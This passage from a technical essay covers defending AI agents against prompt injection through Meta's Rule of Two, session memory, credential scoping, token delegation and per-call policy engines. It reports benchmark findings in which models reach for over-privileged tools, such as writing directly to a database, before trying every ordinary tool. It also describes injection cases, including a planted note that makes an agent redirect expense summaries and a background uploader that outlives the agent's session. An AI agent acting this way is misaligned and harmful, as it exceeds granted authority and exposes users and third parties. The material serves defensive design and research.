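Meta's other examples show that dropping a property often means narrowing it. A travel assistant with [AB] can still make bookings if the user confirms them, and it can open web addresses from trusted sources but not ones it has constructed. A research assistant with [AC] browses freely in a sandbox without the user's logins. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a similar "logged out mode", which lets the agent act on websites without the user's credentials, according to a post by OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, that Willison quoted in October 2025.

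Of Meta's examples, the internal coding agent with [BC] may be the hardest to build. It works on production systems, so Meta suggests filtering everything it reads by author. According to the commentary, this is very difficult for code because most commits (recorded code changes) have no signature proving who made them.

### Changing the configuration during a session

An agent may switch from one permitted pair to another within a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with [AC] and searches the internet, then makes a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and disables communication. Meta leaves out the details and tells developers to make sure no attack can complete the path from [A] to [B] to [C].

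Whether a switch is safe depends on what remains in the model's input. If software blocks the web after the agent has read a hostile page, the page's text is still there. Closing a customer database doesn't remove the records the agent has already read, either. By contrast, an agent can't send anything once software has taken away its last outlet. This gives the following results:

- **[AC] to [AB]** is safe if the agent loses [C] before it gains [B].
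- **[BC] to [AB]** is safe if the agent loses [C] before it reads any untrusted text.
- **[AC] to [BC]** is unsafe, because the hostile text stays in the input while the agent gains private data.
- **[BC] to [AC]** is unsafe if the agent has read private data, because an injection can now tell it to send that data out.
- **[AB] to either of the other pairs** is unsafe for the same reasons.

The unsafe changes need a new session. Ordinary software has to make every switch, since an injection could persuade a model to postpone or reverse it. The switch also has to stop anything the agent started earlier. For example, an injection during the [AC] phase could make the agent start a program that uploads every new file in a folder. Disabling the agent's tools wouldn't stop that program, so the private phase should run in a separate environment.

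A strict lock of this kind can block a lot of legitimate work. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, tested one on multi-step coding tasks, marking content only as trusted or untrusted. It rejected 83.3% (10 of 12) of the harmless workflows that began with an issue. Their own system, which distinguishes four levels of trust and two of sensitivity, rejected none of them and stopped all 12 attacks. They designed both the system and the small set of tests, so its perfect score is weak evidence. The lock's high rejection rate is more credible, because a coding agent that reads an issue usually has to change something afterwards.

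### Willison's objection

Meta's original diagram labelled all three permitted pairs "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available but objected to that label for [AC]. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things can do harm without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

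Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, including those that hold no private data. An agent without [B] may freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only ones that don't matter for its user's security, such as those inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent, but the result now depends almost entirely on what counts as sensitive. The sorting agent, for example, has a token for one public repository and no access to private data. If the project's issue page isn't sensitive, the agent has only [A] and [C] and passes, even though an attacker could make it post a link to a fake download in the project's name. If the page is sensitive, the agent has all three properties and a person has to supervise its comments.

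Meta's diagram gives private user data, company secrets, production settings and source code as examples of [B]. A public issue page resembles none of these, yet a fake download posted there could hurt the project's users more than many leaked secrets would hurt the company. An operator could instead count a system as sensitive if letting an attacker write to it at will would harm someone. By that test, nearly every useful agent that can change something also has [B]. The rule then nearly forbids an agent that reads strangers' text from changing anything important unattended. That is much stricter than "choose two" sounds, and it rules out many agents people want to build.

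### When a session has a memory

The rule resets with each new session, but many agents keep notes from one session to the next. *AGATE* (2026) assumes an attacker who spreads the steps of an attack across sessions and connects them through stored objects.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks. In one example, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a rule. Someone then removes the note, but when the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent produces a complete one with the recipient the attacker chose.

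The benchmark has 288 cases, which the team ran three times on each of four combinations of agent software and model. Agents that had saved a rule from outside content followed it in a later session in 59% to 76% of cases. On average, in 56% of cases they also completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour, so a user would have had little reason to look for a problem. In a smaller test, four unrelated sessions in between lowered the success rate only from 70% to 60% with one model, and from 62.5% to 50% with another.

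The main percentages exclude all cases where the agent didn't save the rule, and the tasks explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to use untrusted content to make Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex overwrite their own memory files, but they tried this only in an initial exploration. Instructions they planted directly in the files could affect both current and later sessions. Hostile text may rarely get into some agents' memory, but a worst-case analysis has to allow for it.

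One question in the commentary on Meta's post is whether [C] includes changes to the agent's own stored notes. An operator doesn't have to count these changes as [C] if [A] and [B] carry over with the notes. A session that loads notes from an earlier session with untrusted input then starts with [A], and one that loads notes containing private data starts with [B]. An assistant that remembers everything will soon start every session with both, and can then comply only by giving up [C]. Keeping a separate memory for each kind of work postpones this, as long as the agent can't copy text between memories.

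### Two compliant agents

The invented organisation's sorting agent and coding agent could each pass the rule. The sorting agent has [A] and [C] if the issue page isn't sensitive. The coding agent reads only the team's own work orders, so its operator gives it [B] and [C]. Together the two agents have all three, and a stranger's text can reach the source code through a work order.

Hegelich and colleagues describe the same problem with agents that share files on a disk, where each agent's steps look harmless but in combination can leak data. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal argument that the safety of a system can't follow from the safety of its individual agents. In one of its constructions, several agents each run a piece of a dangerous program and send their results to another agent. Nobody requests the dangerous program, but together the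 agents compute it. A monitor that read every agent's context would reduce this to the case of a single agent, but the agents may belong to different parties.

An operator can still check a particular system as a whole. The error in the example is labelling the coding agent as lacking [A]. The operator should follow untrusted content and private data through the chain before assigning the letters. The coding agent then has all three properties and fails the rule.

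### Ranking effects by their consequences

Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege and says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in its answers. Many useful agents need all three properties. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, argues that companies will deploy these agents anyway and should concentrate on limiting the damage. To do that, an operator needs to know how bad each effect the agent can cause would be.

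How bad an effect is mostly depends on how severe it is for one person or organisation, how much of it the operator can undo, and how many people it affects. An effect ranks higher than another if it is worse on one of these counts and at least as bad on the other two, so the ranking doesn't require a score. The table applies this to three invented agents.

- The clinic agent reads patients' messages and records and marks each message as urgent or routine. A nurse reads urgent messages the same day and routine ones within three days.
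- The coding agent maintains a company's production systems and reads only text that verified staff have written.
- The booking agent reads requests for a village hall, checks an unpublished calendar that shows times but no names, and adds or cancels bookings. It answers the sender with one of three prepared replies.

| | Clinic agent | Coding agent | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | [AB] | [BC] | [ABC] |
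| Rule of Two | Allows it | Allows it | Requires supervision |
| Worst effect | Urgent messages marked as routine | Main database deleted by mistake | All bookings cancelled |
| Severity | A patient could die | A customer loses its records | A group loses its room for an evening |
| What the operator can undo | Nothing, once care comes too late | All but the last day's entries | Every booking, from a saved copy |
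| Number affected | Up to 60 patients a day | 5,000 customers | 40 groups |

The booking agent is the only one that fails the rule, although it is the least dangerous in every respect. The clinic agent passes because it only shows text to a nurse, but a patient can die if it wrongly labels a case "routine". The coding agent passes because no stranger can steer it, but it can still make a serious mistake.

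The three counts don't settle whether the clinic agent or the coding agent is worse, since one threatens fewer people with greater harm. For losses in money, the operator can use a simple estimate:

L = s × n × (1 − r)

Here s is the loss to each person or organisation if nobody repairs anything, n is the number affected, and r is the share of the loss that the operator can recover. If losing the database would cost each of 5,000 customers $1,000 and the nightly backup restores 98% of the value, L is $1,000 × 5,000 × 0.02, or $100,000. If hourly backups restore 99.8%, L falls to $10,000. The agent must not be able to delete the backups. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach.

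A death doesn't fit into that formula, and an operator may decide that no agent should be able to cause one. The clinic could have a nurse read every message the same day and use the agent's marks only to choose which to read first. An attacker could then delay a message by hours but not days. This would save the nurses less time, and if a delay of a few hours could still be fatal, the clinic would have to stop using the agent's marks or check for emergencies another way.

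The number of people affected should include those outside the organisation, who had no say in the decision. Wang and colleagues sorted their attacks by whether the victim was the user, the workspace owner or an outsider. Once an agent had saved the hostile rule, attacks against outsiders succeeded 80% of the time with one agent system and 64% with the other, about as often as attacks against users.

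Which combinations to rule out also depends on how long an attack or error can continue. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* describes a finance agent that still had access to vendors' bank details after the employee who set it up had left. The article recommends starting with agents that combine sensitive data, broad permissions and outside exposure with long-lived credentials and no clear owner. An agent without an owner could cancel bookings every week without anyone noticing, and these small effects can add up to a large one.

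The ranking takes longer to apply than the rule and relies on estimates that a team eager for approval can skew. It also leaves out likelihood. Any member of the public can try to attack the booking agent, whereas the coding agent deletes the database only if it makes a particular mistake. The operator can assume that attacks succeed and use test results to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but the rate of a mistake that has never happened in testing is hard to estimate.

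## Granting permissions before the agent runs

An operator who knows which effects are unacceptable can prevent many of them before the agent starts by deciding which permissions each identity gets and for how long.

Suppose a wholesaler buys from 400 suppliers. Its agent reads the invoices that arrive by email, matches each one with a purchase order and prepares the payment. Anyone can write to the invoice address, so the agent reads untrusted content. To save time, an administrator lets the agent use the finance manager's login. That login can read every mailbox in the department and change suppliers' bank details. It can also pay any amount to any account from a balance of $2 million, so an attacker who steers the agent could take all of it.

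### From a borrowed login to a narrow grant

The wholesaler should begin by giving the agent its own identity. A new account with the manager's permissions would be just as dangerous, but the wholesaler can remove its permissions or disable it without interrupting the manager's work. The wholesaler can also see from the logs which actions the agent took. Each agent needs a separate account, because an account shared by ten agents must have every permission that any of them needs, which gives each agent all of those permissions.

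*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), also recommends this. It advises developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys, and operators to keep a register of agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it.

When an agent works on a person's behalf, it should be able to do only what both of them may do. If Eₐ is the agent's effective permissions and Eₚ the person's, both worked out with the earlier formula, the grant is:

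Eₐ ∩ Eₚ

Using Eₚ alone brings back the borrowed login, while Eₐ alone lets people do through the agent what they couldn't do themselves. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file systems of a company's devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. If the software had also checked the employee's permissions, the deletion would have failed.

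The overlap can still be large. An injection does more harm when the finance manager starts the run than when a junior clerk does. A scheduled run has no user whose permissions can be checked, so the operator has to set its permissions in advance.

For an agent that answers strangers, the person in the formula could be the stranger. If the GitLost workflow had let its agent read only what the issue's author could read, the agent could not have read the private repository. But a stranger can't set labels on GitHub, so an agent that sorts issues would need permission to set labels as the one exception.

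The next choice is which resources to name. A wildcard such as "every mailbox whose name begins with invoices" also covers mailboxes that someone creates next year. Naming only the mailbox the agent needs excludes all others, but the agent can still access everything in that one, including mail unrelated to invoices. Someone also has to update the list when the business changes, but people will notice a missing entry because it causes an error. They may not notice an unnecessary entry until an attacker uses it.

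The agent should start with read access to each named resource and get write access only where the task requires it. Read-only access prevents changes and deletions, but the agent can still leak what it reads if it has any way to send data out.

The wholesaler's agent needs some write access, since its job is to prepare payments. Proposing a payment and making it should be separate permissions, held by different identities. The agent can then draft a payment, and a separate payment program or a clerk releases it. An attacker can still write a convincing draft, but can't move money with the agent's account alone.

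The agent's permissions have to separate proposing a change from merging it. On GitHub, a token that can push a proposed change to a branch can generally also merge it into the main branch, because both use the same write permission. The operator needs a rule on the main branch that requires someone else's approval before a merge, and the agent must not be able to change that rule.

Suppose the payment program releases drafts of up to $5,000 automatically and sends larger ones to a clerk. The program then needs an allowlist of recipients, in this case the bank accounts already on file for the 400 suppliers. Similar lists can restrict the agent's emails to suppliers' registered addresses and its network connections to the mail and order systems.

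An allowlist works only if the agent can't edit it. If the agent is allowed to update suppliers' bank details, an attacker can have it change an account number and then draft the payment. The list also still permits payments to every recipient on it, so a dishonest supplier, or someone who has taken over a supplier's mailbox, can try to get an invoice paid twice. A network destination may also be too broad an entry, since an agent that can reach a file-sharing site can upload files to the attacker's account there as well as to the company's.

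Limits on amount and rate reduce the loss that is still possible. The $5,000 limit on each payment isn't enough, because 400 payments of that size would empty the account. If the payment program also stops at a daily total of c, and someone would notice the fraud within d days, the loss is at most c × d. With a daily limit of $20,000 and a three-day weekend before anyone notices, the most that could be lost is $60,000, all of it paid into the accounts of known suppliers.

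The payment program has to keep this count across all runs. If each run had its own allowance of $20,000, an attacker who could start ten runs a day could move $200,000 a day. An attacker can also use up the shared allowance to delay genuine payments.

The last part of the grant is its expiry time. Expiry removes standing permissions, which remain in force whether or not a current task needs them. If the agent works for 20 minutes a day and has access only then, it has access about 1.4% of the time. As with GitHub's one-hour tokens, this does little against injection, because a hostile invoice takes effect during those 20 minutes. Expiry mainly protects against stolen credentials and forgotten agents.

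If software automatically renews a one-hour token for years, the permission lasts for years despite the token's expiry date. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can also remain valid after its task is complete, or expire before the task is finished. They warn that asking people to renew permission too often leads to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants, so very short grants work best where software can issue them without asking anyone.

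### How the agent holds its credentials

An agent exercises its permissions with a credential. The simplest kind is a static API key, a fixed secret that the agent sends with each request. Engineers call this a bearer secret because anyone who has it can use it, and the service can't distinguish the agent from someone who stole the key.

Shortening a credential's lifetime limits what a thief gains. A credential copied at a random moment remains valid, on average, for half its lifetime, which is six months for a key that lasts a year and 30 minutes for a token that lasts an hour. But if the agent uses a long-lived key to obtain new tokens, the thief will take the key instead.

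An agent needs a credential to get a credential, which Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox. They suggest separating proof of identity from permission to act. The platform that runs the agent confirms its identity, which only lets the agent ask for permission. A separate service then checks the user, the policy and the proposed call before issuing that permission. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing such identities to running programs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) include it among the standards they consider for a project at NIST, the US standards institute.

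The operator can also bind a token to one machine. The machine creates a private and public key pair, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The machine then signs the action, address and time of each request with the private key. The service accepts the request only if the signature matches the public key identified by that fingerprint. DPoP is one standard that works this way, and NIST discussed it in an August 2026 post, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.

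Binding a token to a private key makes a copied token useless elsewhere if the key is in a security chip that never releases it. If the key is in a file next to the token, a thief can take both. Binding does not stop a prompt-injected agent, because that agent runs on the right machine and gets a valid signature for whatever the attacker asks.

A proxy can keep the credential away from the agent altogether:

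1. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a credential, or with a worthless placeholder.
2. The proxy identifies the agent and checks the destination and the action against fixed rules.
3. If the rules allow the request, the proxy attaches the real credential and forwards it.
4. The proxy removes any trace of the credential from the answer and returns the rest to the agent.

An attacker who steers the agent then can't make it reveal the key, which would have prevented the theft Microsoft demonstrated in Claude Code's GitHub Action. The key can still leak to another site if the proxy follows a redirect there with the key attached. Some services also have test pages that repeat the request they received, so a proxy that doesn't remove the key from responses could pass it to the agent.

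### The proxy as a confused deputy

A proxy acts with its own authority on requests from others, as the compiler at Tymshare did. Suppose the wholesaler's proxy holds one key to the payment system for both the invoice agent and a treasury program that moves money between accounts. If the proxy attaches the key to every request sent to the payment system's address, the invoice agent can use the treasury functions too. It can do this without stealing the key, because the proxy makes its requests valid.

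The proxy therefore has to know which agent is making a request, and for whom. One way to do this is to give each run a short-lived handle tied to one task. The proxy looks up the permissions for that handle, applies only those, and uses a separate credential for each agent where the service allows it. If the handle works only from the agent's own environment, programs running elsewhere can't use it.

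The rules also have to cover the action and its arguments. Hostile text might include the attacker's own key for an approved file-sharing site, so that the agent uploads files to the attacker's account. A proxy would prevent this if it always replaced the agent's key with the company's, but not if it added a key only when none was present.

Even a well-built proxy can't distinguish between allowed requests that come from the clerk's task and those that come from a hostile invoice, so the operator should count everything the proxy would forward when working out the most the agent can do.

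### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts on Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. The companies had used OAuth, the usual standard for letting one service act on another without sharing a password, to connect Salesforce to Drift, a sales chat agent owned by Salesloft. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected.

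Salesloft's investigation found that the attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export records and searched those records for passwords and keys to other services. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the copied data. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August.

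The attacker didn't need to inject a prompt, and the chat agent didn't need to run. In the GitHub MCP case and GitLost, by contrast, the credential never left its place, and the agent misused it on an attacker's behalf. The usual protections do very different amounts in the two cases:

| Protection | Against a stolen credential | Against a credential the agent misuses |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Leaves the thief less time | Does little, because the agent acts within the lifetime |
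| Binding to a machine or network | Prevents use elsewhere | Does nothing |
| Proxy | Leaves no key in the agent to steal | Blocks only what its rules refuse |
| Fewer permissions | Limits what the thief can do | Limits what the agent can do |

The identity company Okta reported that attempts to use its Drift token failed because Okta accepted the connection only from listed network addresses. This is good evidence for binding tokens to addresses, but binding wouldn't stop an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's own environment, which the Drift attacker had entered.

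The theft also shows a weakness of proxies. One vendor stored tokens for hundreds of companies, so the attacker didn't have to break into each one. A proxy that holds credentials for every agent in a company is a similar target. It should run on a separate machine, issue or fetch short-lived tokens where it can, and hold no permission that its agents don't need.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

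An agent often gives part of its task to another agent, and the simplest way to let that agent work is to pass on the token. An ordinary OAuth access token then gives the second agent the same permissions as the first. The issuer has usually signed the token's contents, so the holder can't remove a permission without invalidating the token. The holder can pass on the whole token, keep it, or ask the issuer for another.

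Surapani and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment, and the agent hands this to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can identify the caller, but it can't detect that the user asked only for a summary.

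OAuth token exchange (internet standard RFC 8693) lets an agent request a narrower token. The agent sends the issuer the token it holds, called the subject token, and states which service and permissions the new token should cover. It may add a second token that identifies the sub-agent as the actor. The issuer checks the request against its policy and returns a new token that names both the user and the actor. After further exchanges, the token can also list earlier actors, but under the standard, services are not to base access decisions on those earlier names.

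The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower. If the agent requests the same permissions and the issuer's policy allows it, the sub-agent gets them all. The issuer might also leave the actor out of the token, and then the service can't distinguish the sub-agent from the user. An operator who relies on token exchange has to check the issuer's policy as well as the agent's requests.

Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without asking the issuer. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The issuer has a secret key K and computes the first signature from the identifier. Each holder who adds a caveat computes a new signature from the old one:

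s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code. The holder passes on the identifier, all the caveats and only the newest signature. Someone who receives s₂ would need s₁ to remove the caveat c₂, and can't work out s₁ from s₂. The service has K, so it can recompute every signature and check that the last one matches and that every caveat holds.

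Suppose a clerk starts the wholesaler's agent at 10:00. The agent asks a matching agent to compare today's invoices with orders, and the matching agent asks a scanning agent to extract the figures from invoice 4471. The clerk's authority passes through two hops:

| Holder | With token exchange | With a macaroon |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Token for the clerk: read invoices and orders, draft payments, until 11:00 | The same permissions, with signature s₀ |
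| Matching agent | New token from the issuer: read invoices and orders, until 10:10, with the matching agent as actor | Caveat c₁: "read only, until 10:10", with signature s₁ |
| Scanning agent | New token from the issuer: read invoice 4471, until 10:02, with the scanning agent as actor and the matching agent as earlier actor | Caveat c₂: "invoice 4471 only, until 10:02", with signature s₂ |

If invoice 4471 contains an injection, the scanning agent can use its token to read only that invoice, which the attacker already wrote. With the original token, it could have read every invoice and drafted payments. The figures it returns may still contain hostile text, which the matching agent will read while holding its own wider token.

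Both columns depend on a service that can check a restriction as specific as one invoice. Ordinary OAuth scopes are coarser. For example, Surapani and colleagues point out that "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an agent include structured details in its request for permission, such as a document number or an amount, but the service has to understand them. The service also has to understand macaroon caveats, and it should refuse any it doesn't recognise, since ignoring one would widen the permission.

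Checking a macaroon's signature this way requires K, and anyone who has K can also create new macaroons. That is acceptable within one service but awkward among many. Biscuit tokens solve this with public keys. The issuer signs the first block of the token and includes a public key for the next block. The holder receives the matching private key, uses it to sign a block of further restrictions, and includes a new public key for whoever comes next. Any service with the issuer's public key can check the whole token, but only the issuer can create a new one.

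With either format, a holder can still forget to add a restriction, and a hijacked agent can deliberately pass on its full token. The software that starts sub-agents should therefore narrow the token, rather than leave that choice to the model. Two sub-agents with narrow tokens can also combine what they learn, so the operator still needs to work out what all the agents in the chain can do together.

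Newer designs record more about the task. Surapani and colleagues describe Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens, which combine the agent's identity, its narrowed authority and a record of how it got that authority. They call these early proposals. Their usefulness will depend on whether tool servers adopt them and agree on a vocabulary. An operator building a system now will probably use token exchange, and macaroons or Biscuits where it controls the services that check them.

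### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues define least privilege for agents at five levels, which an operator can use as a checklist before approving a grant. Applied to the wholesaler, they give:

| Level | What to ask | The wholesaler's grant | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools can the agent see? | Read the invoice mailbox, look up an order, draft a payment, email a supplier | Everything these four tools can do |
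| Invocation | Does the current step need this tool? | Separate tokens for matching and scanning | The main agent has all four tools at every step |
| Argument | Which object, recipient or amount may the call name? | Bank accounts on file, up to $5,000 automatically and $20,000 a day | False or repeated invoices from listed suppliers |
| Data | How much of the result reaches the model? | Order lookups return amounts and delivery status, without bank details | Prices and quantities, which could leak in an email to a competing supplier |
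| Delegation | Can a sub-agent get more than its subtask needs? | The scanning agent gets one invoice for two minutes | Hostile text in what it returns |

Many permission grants specify only which tools an agent may use. An operator may remove the payment tool and consider the job done, although the remaining email tool accepts any recipient. Surapani and colleagues find a similar limitation in cloud providers' systems. AWS, for example, can restrict which groups of actions an agent on its Bedrock service may use, but the agent's credential doesn't show which user's task justifies a call.

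The data level is the easiest to overlook, because a tool that returns too much still works. If the order lookup returned each supplier's full record, the model could read 400 sets of bank details it doesn't need. The tool's code can remove those fields without affecting the agent's work.

The invocation level is the hardest to settle in advance because nobody knows, when granting permissions, which step the agent will be on. The checklist also has no level for time, or for what several permitted calls reveal together, though Surapani and colleagues discuss both elsewhere. They add that a least-privilege mechanism should be judged on wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks it prevents. If a wholesaler's controls refuse one genuine invoice in ten, its staff may soon go back to using the manager's login. There are no agreed criteria yet for judging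 these mechanisms.

### What official and professional guidance advises

Much of the official guidance recommends these practices, but none of the documents below makes them compulsory. The Five Eyes guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced on 1 May 2026, is the most specific. Besides separate identities and minimal permissions, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to:

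- replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete;
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use, and demand a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call;
- allow only approved tools, in approved versions;
- separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator";
- stop agents from changing their own permissions, and let them delegate without approval only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

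Some of these recommendations have limits that the agencies don't state. Requiring a fresh proof before every call stops a thief with a copied token, but an agent compromised by prompt injection can still supply the proof. The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to approve actions of moderate risk, but their approvals are not independent if they all read the same malicious invoice.

The agencies' broadest recommendation, stricter than any single control, is that organisations should use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The wholesaler's agent handles payments, so it would probably not qualify even after all the narrowing described above. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the same document's detailed controls for high-stakes actions. But the agencies say that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and expand gradually, so the restriction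 may work better for a first deployment than as a permanent rule.

NIST has so far offered mostly principles and questions rather than instructions. A February 2026 draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists existing standards that might work for agents, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and NIST is seeking comments on it. The paper covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. In its August post, NIST wrote that tightly scoped tokens, valid only for a named service, are already possible. It also warned that replacing API keys with a modern protocol doesn't by itself end broad access, because the new tokens can carry the same broad roles.

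NIST (2026) followed on 15 September with final guidelines for keeping tokens from attackers. On 27 October came ten design principles in a post by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for a distinct identity for every agent, and for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The project, which NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* describes, is still collecting comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

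OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, starts from risks. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* ranks tool misuse second and identity and privilege abuse third. OWASP also argues for "least agency", a broader principle than least privilege, which means that an operator shouldn't give an agent autonomy the task doesn't need. If matching an invoice with an order takes only a fixed comparison, the wholesaler could use an ordinary program for it and keep the model for invoices in unusual formats. The Five Eyes agencies similarly suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive tasks, and they recommend OWASP's work for identifying threats.

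AWS's general advice for its permission system is to give programs temporary credentials through roles instead of long-lived keys, and the Five Eyes agencies give similar advice. Specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute recommend backups that can't be altered, which still protect data if the limits on permissions fail. The Five Eyes agencies also want operators to be able to roll a system back, but don't say in their guidance that the backups must be out of reach of the agent's credentials.

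An operator can't fully settle an agent's permissions in advance without knowing what the agent will need to do. In NIST's questions from February, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when "its required actions might not be fully predictable" at deployment. The wholesaler can set permissions in advance because its invoices are alike and its agent needs the same four tools every day. A general office assistant might need the calendar on Monday and the contracts folder on Tuesday. Its operator must either grant access to both in advance, which lets the assistant read contracts even on days it doesn't need them, or leave some access decisions to be made during the run.

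## Narrowing permissions while the agent runs

Permissions broad enough for everything a general office assistant might do are too broad for any one task. Software can narrow them while the agent runs by working out what the current task needs and refusing everything else.

The identity's own permissions remain the outer limit. If E is the identity's effective permissions and P is what the run-time rules allow, the agent can do only what is in both:

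E ∩ P

A mistake in P therefore can't give the agent anything beyond E. But if P is far too broad, the agent has all of E again, so the operator still has to keep E as small as the work permits.

Suppose a project's maintenance agent can read and change code in 20 repositories, answer issues and send email. A maintainer asks it to "summarise new issues and label them". For this, it needs only to read the new issues in one repository and set labels on them. During this task, its other permissions only add to what an attacker could do.

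### Whether models choose the weaker tool by themselves

Run-time rules would matter less if models avoided powerful tools whenever a weaker one was enough. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools that can each complete it, three in the ordinary way and three with more privilege. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager and can either use the personnel system or write directly to the database.

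The ordinary tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent, within five turns, used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The better models also turned to powerful tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

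General safety training didn't reliably reduce the use of excessive privilege. It made two small models refuse far more harmful requests, but one model's rate of excessive privilege use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructing models to use the least privilege helped, though less once the ordinary tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at excessive privilege use worked best. It reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% and left its scores on general tests almost unchanged.

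*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* tests a simpler approach, adding a privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10 to every tool's description. This lowered the rate of over-privileged tool selection by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant notes in the same format did not lower it. On most models, however, the labels mainly led agents to try all the ordinary tools before using the powerful one. When the labels were combined with a least-privilege instruction, the share of scenarios that agents completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best case.

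These tests did not include an attacker. An attacker who steers an agent will pick the powerful tool on purpose, and a label may help the attacker find it. Labels and training can reduce accidents, but only software outside the model can withhold the tool from an attacker.

### AgentDojo, the common test

AgentDojo gives an agent simulated email, calendar, chat, travel and banking accounts, with 11 to 28 tools in each setting. It has 97 user tasks, such as finding out who is invited to an event, and 629 attack scenarios, in which text returned by a tool is written to make the agent do something else. The benchmark records how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how often it completes the user's task.

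*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) analysed AgentDojo's published runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 300 of 629 runs. All of these runs used one standard form of attack, which didn't adapt to defences. The same attack failed in all 20 of Shavit's trials on the newer GPT-5.2, so there was nothing for a defence to improve.

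A low attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore shows that a defence protects an easily misled model from known attack texts. This is weak evidence that a filter can recognise hostile text, but better evidence for a control outside the model, because it has to work after the model has been fooled. A fixed attack still doesn't test whether an attacker who knows the control's rules could find harmful calls that those rules permit.

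### A policy engine that checks each call

A policy engine is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe an engine whose rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. A rule for the labelling task could look like this in simplified form:

allow set_label if repository = "parser" and label in ["bug", "question", "feature"]

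The engine checks each proposed call against the current policy. If a rule allows the call, the tool runs. If no rule matches, the engine blocks the call and returns an error with the reason, so the agent can try another way. The same call under the same policy always gets the same decision, however persuasive the text that led the agent to propose it.

Nobody could write rules by hand for every request to a general assistant. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email:

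1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools that read mail, look up Slack details and post messages.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows so that it can post only to that name.
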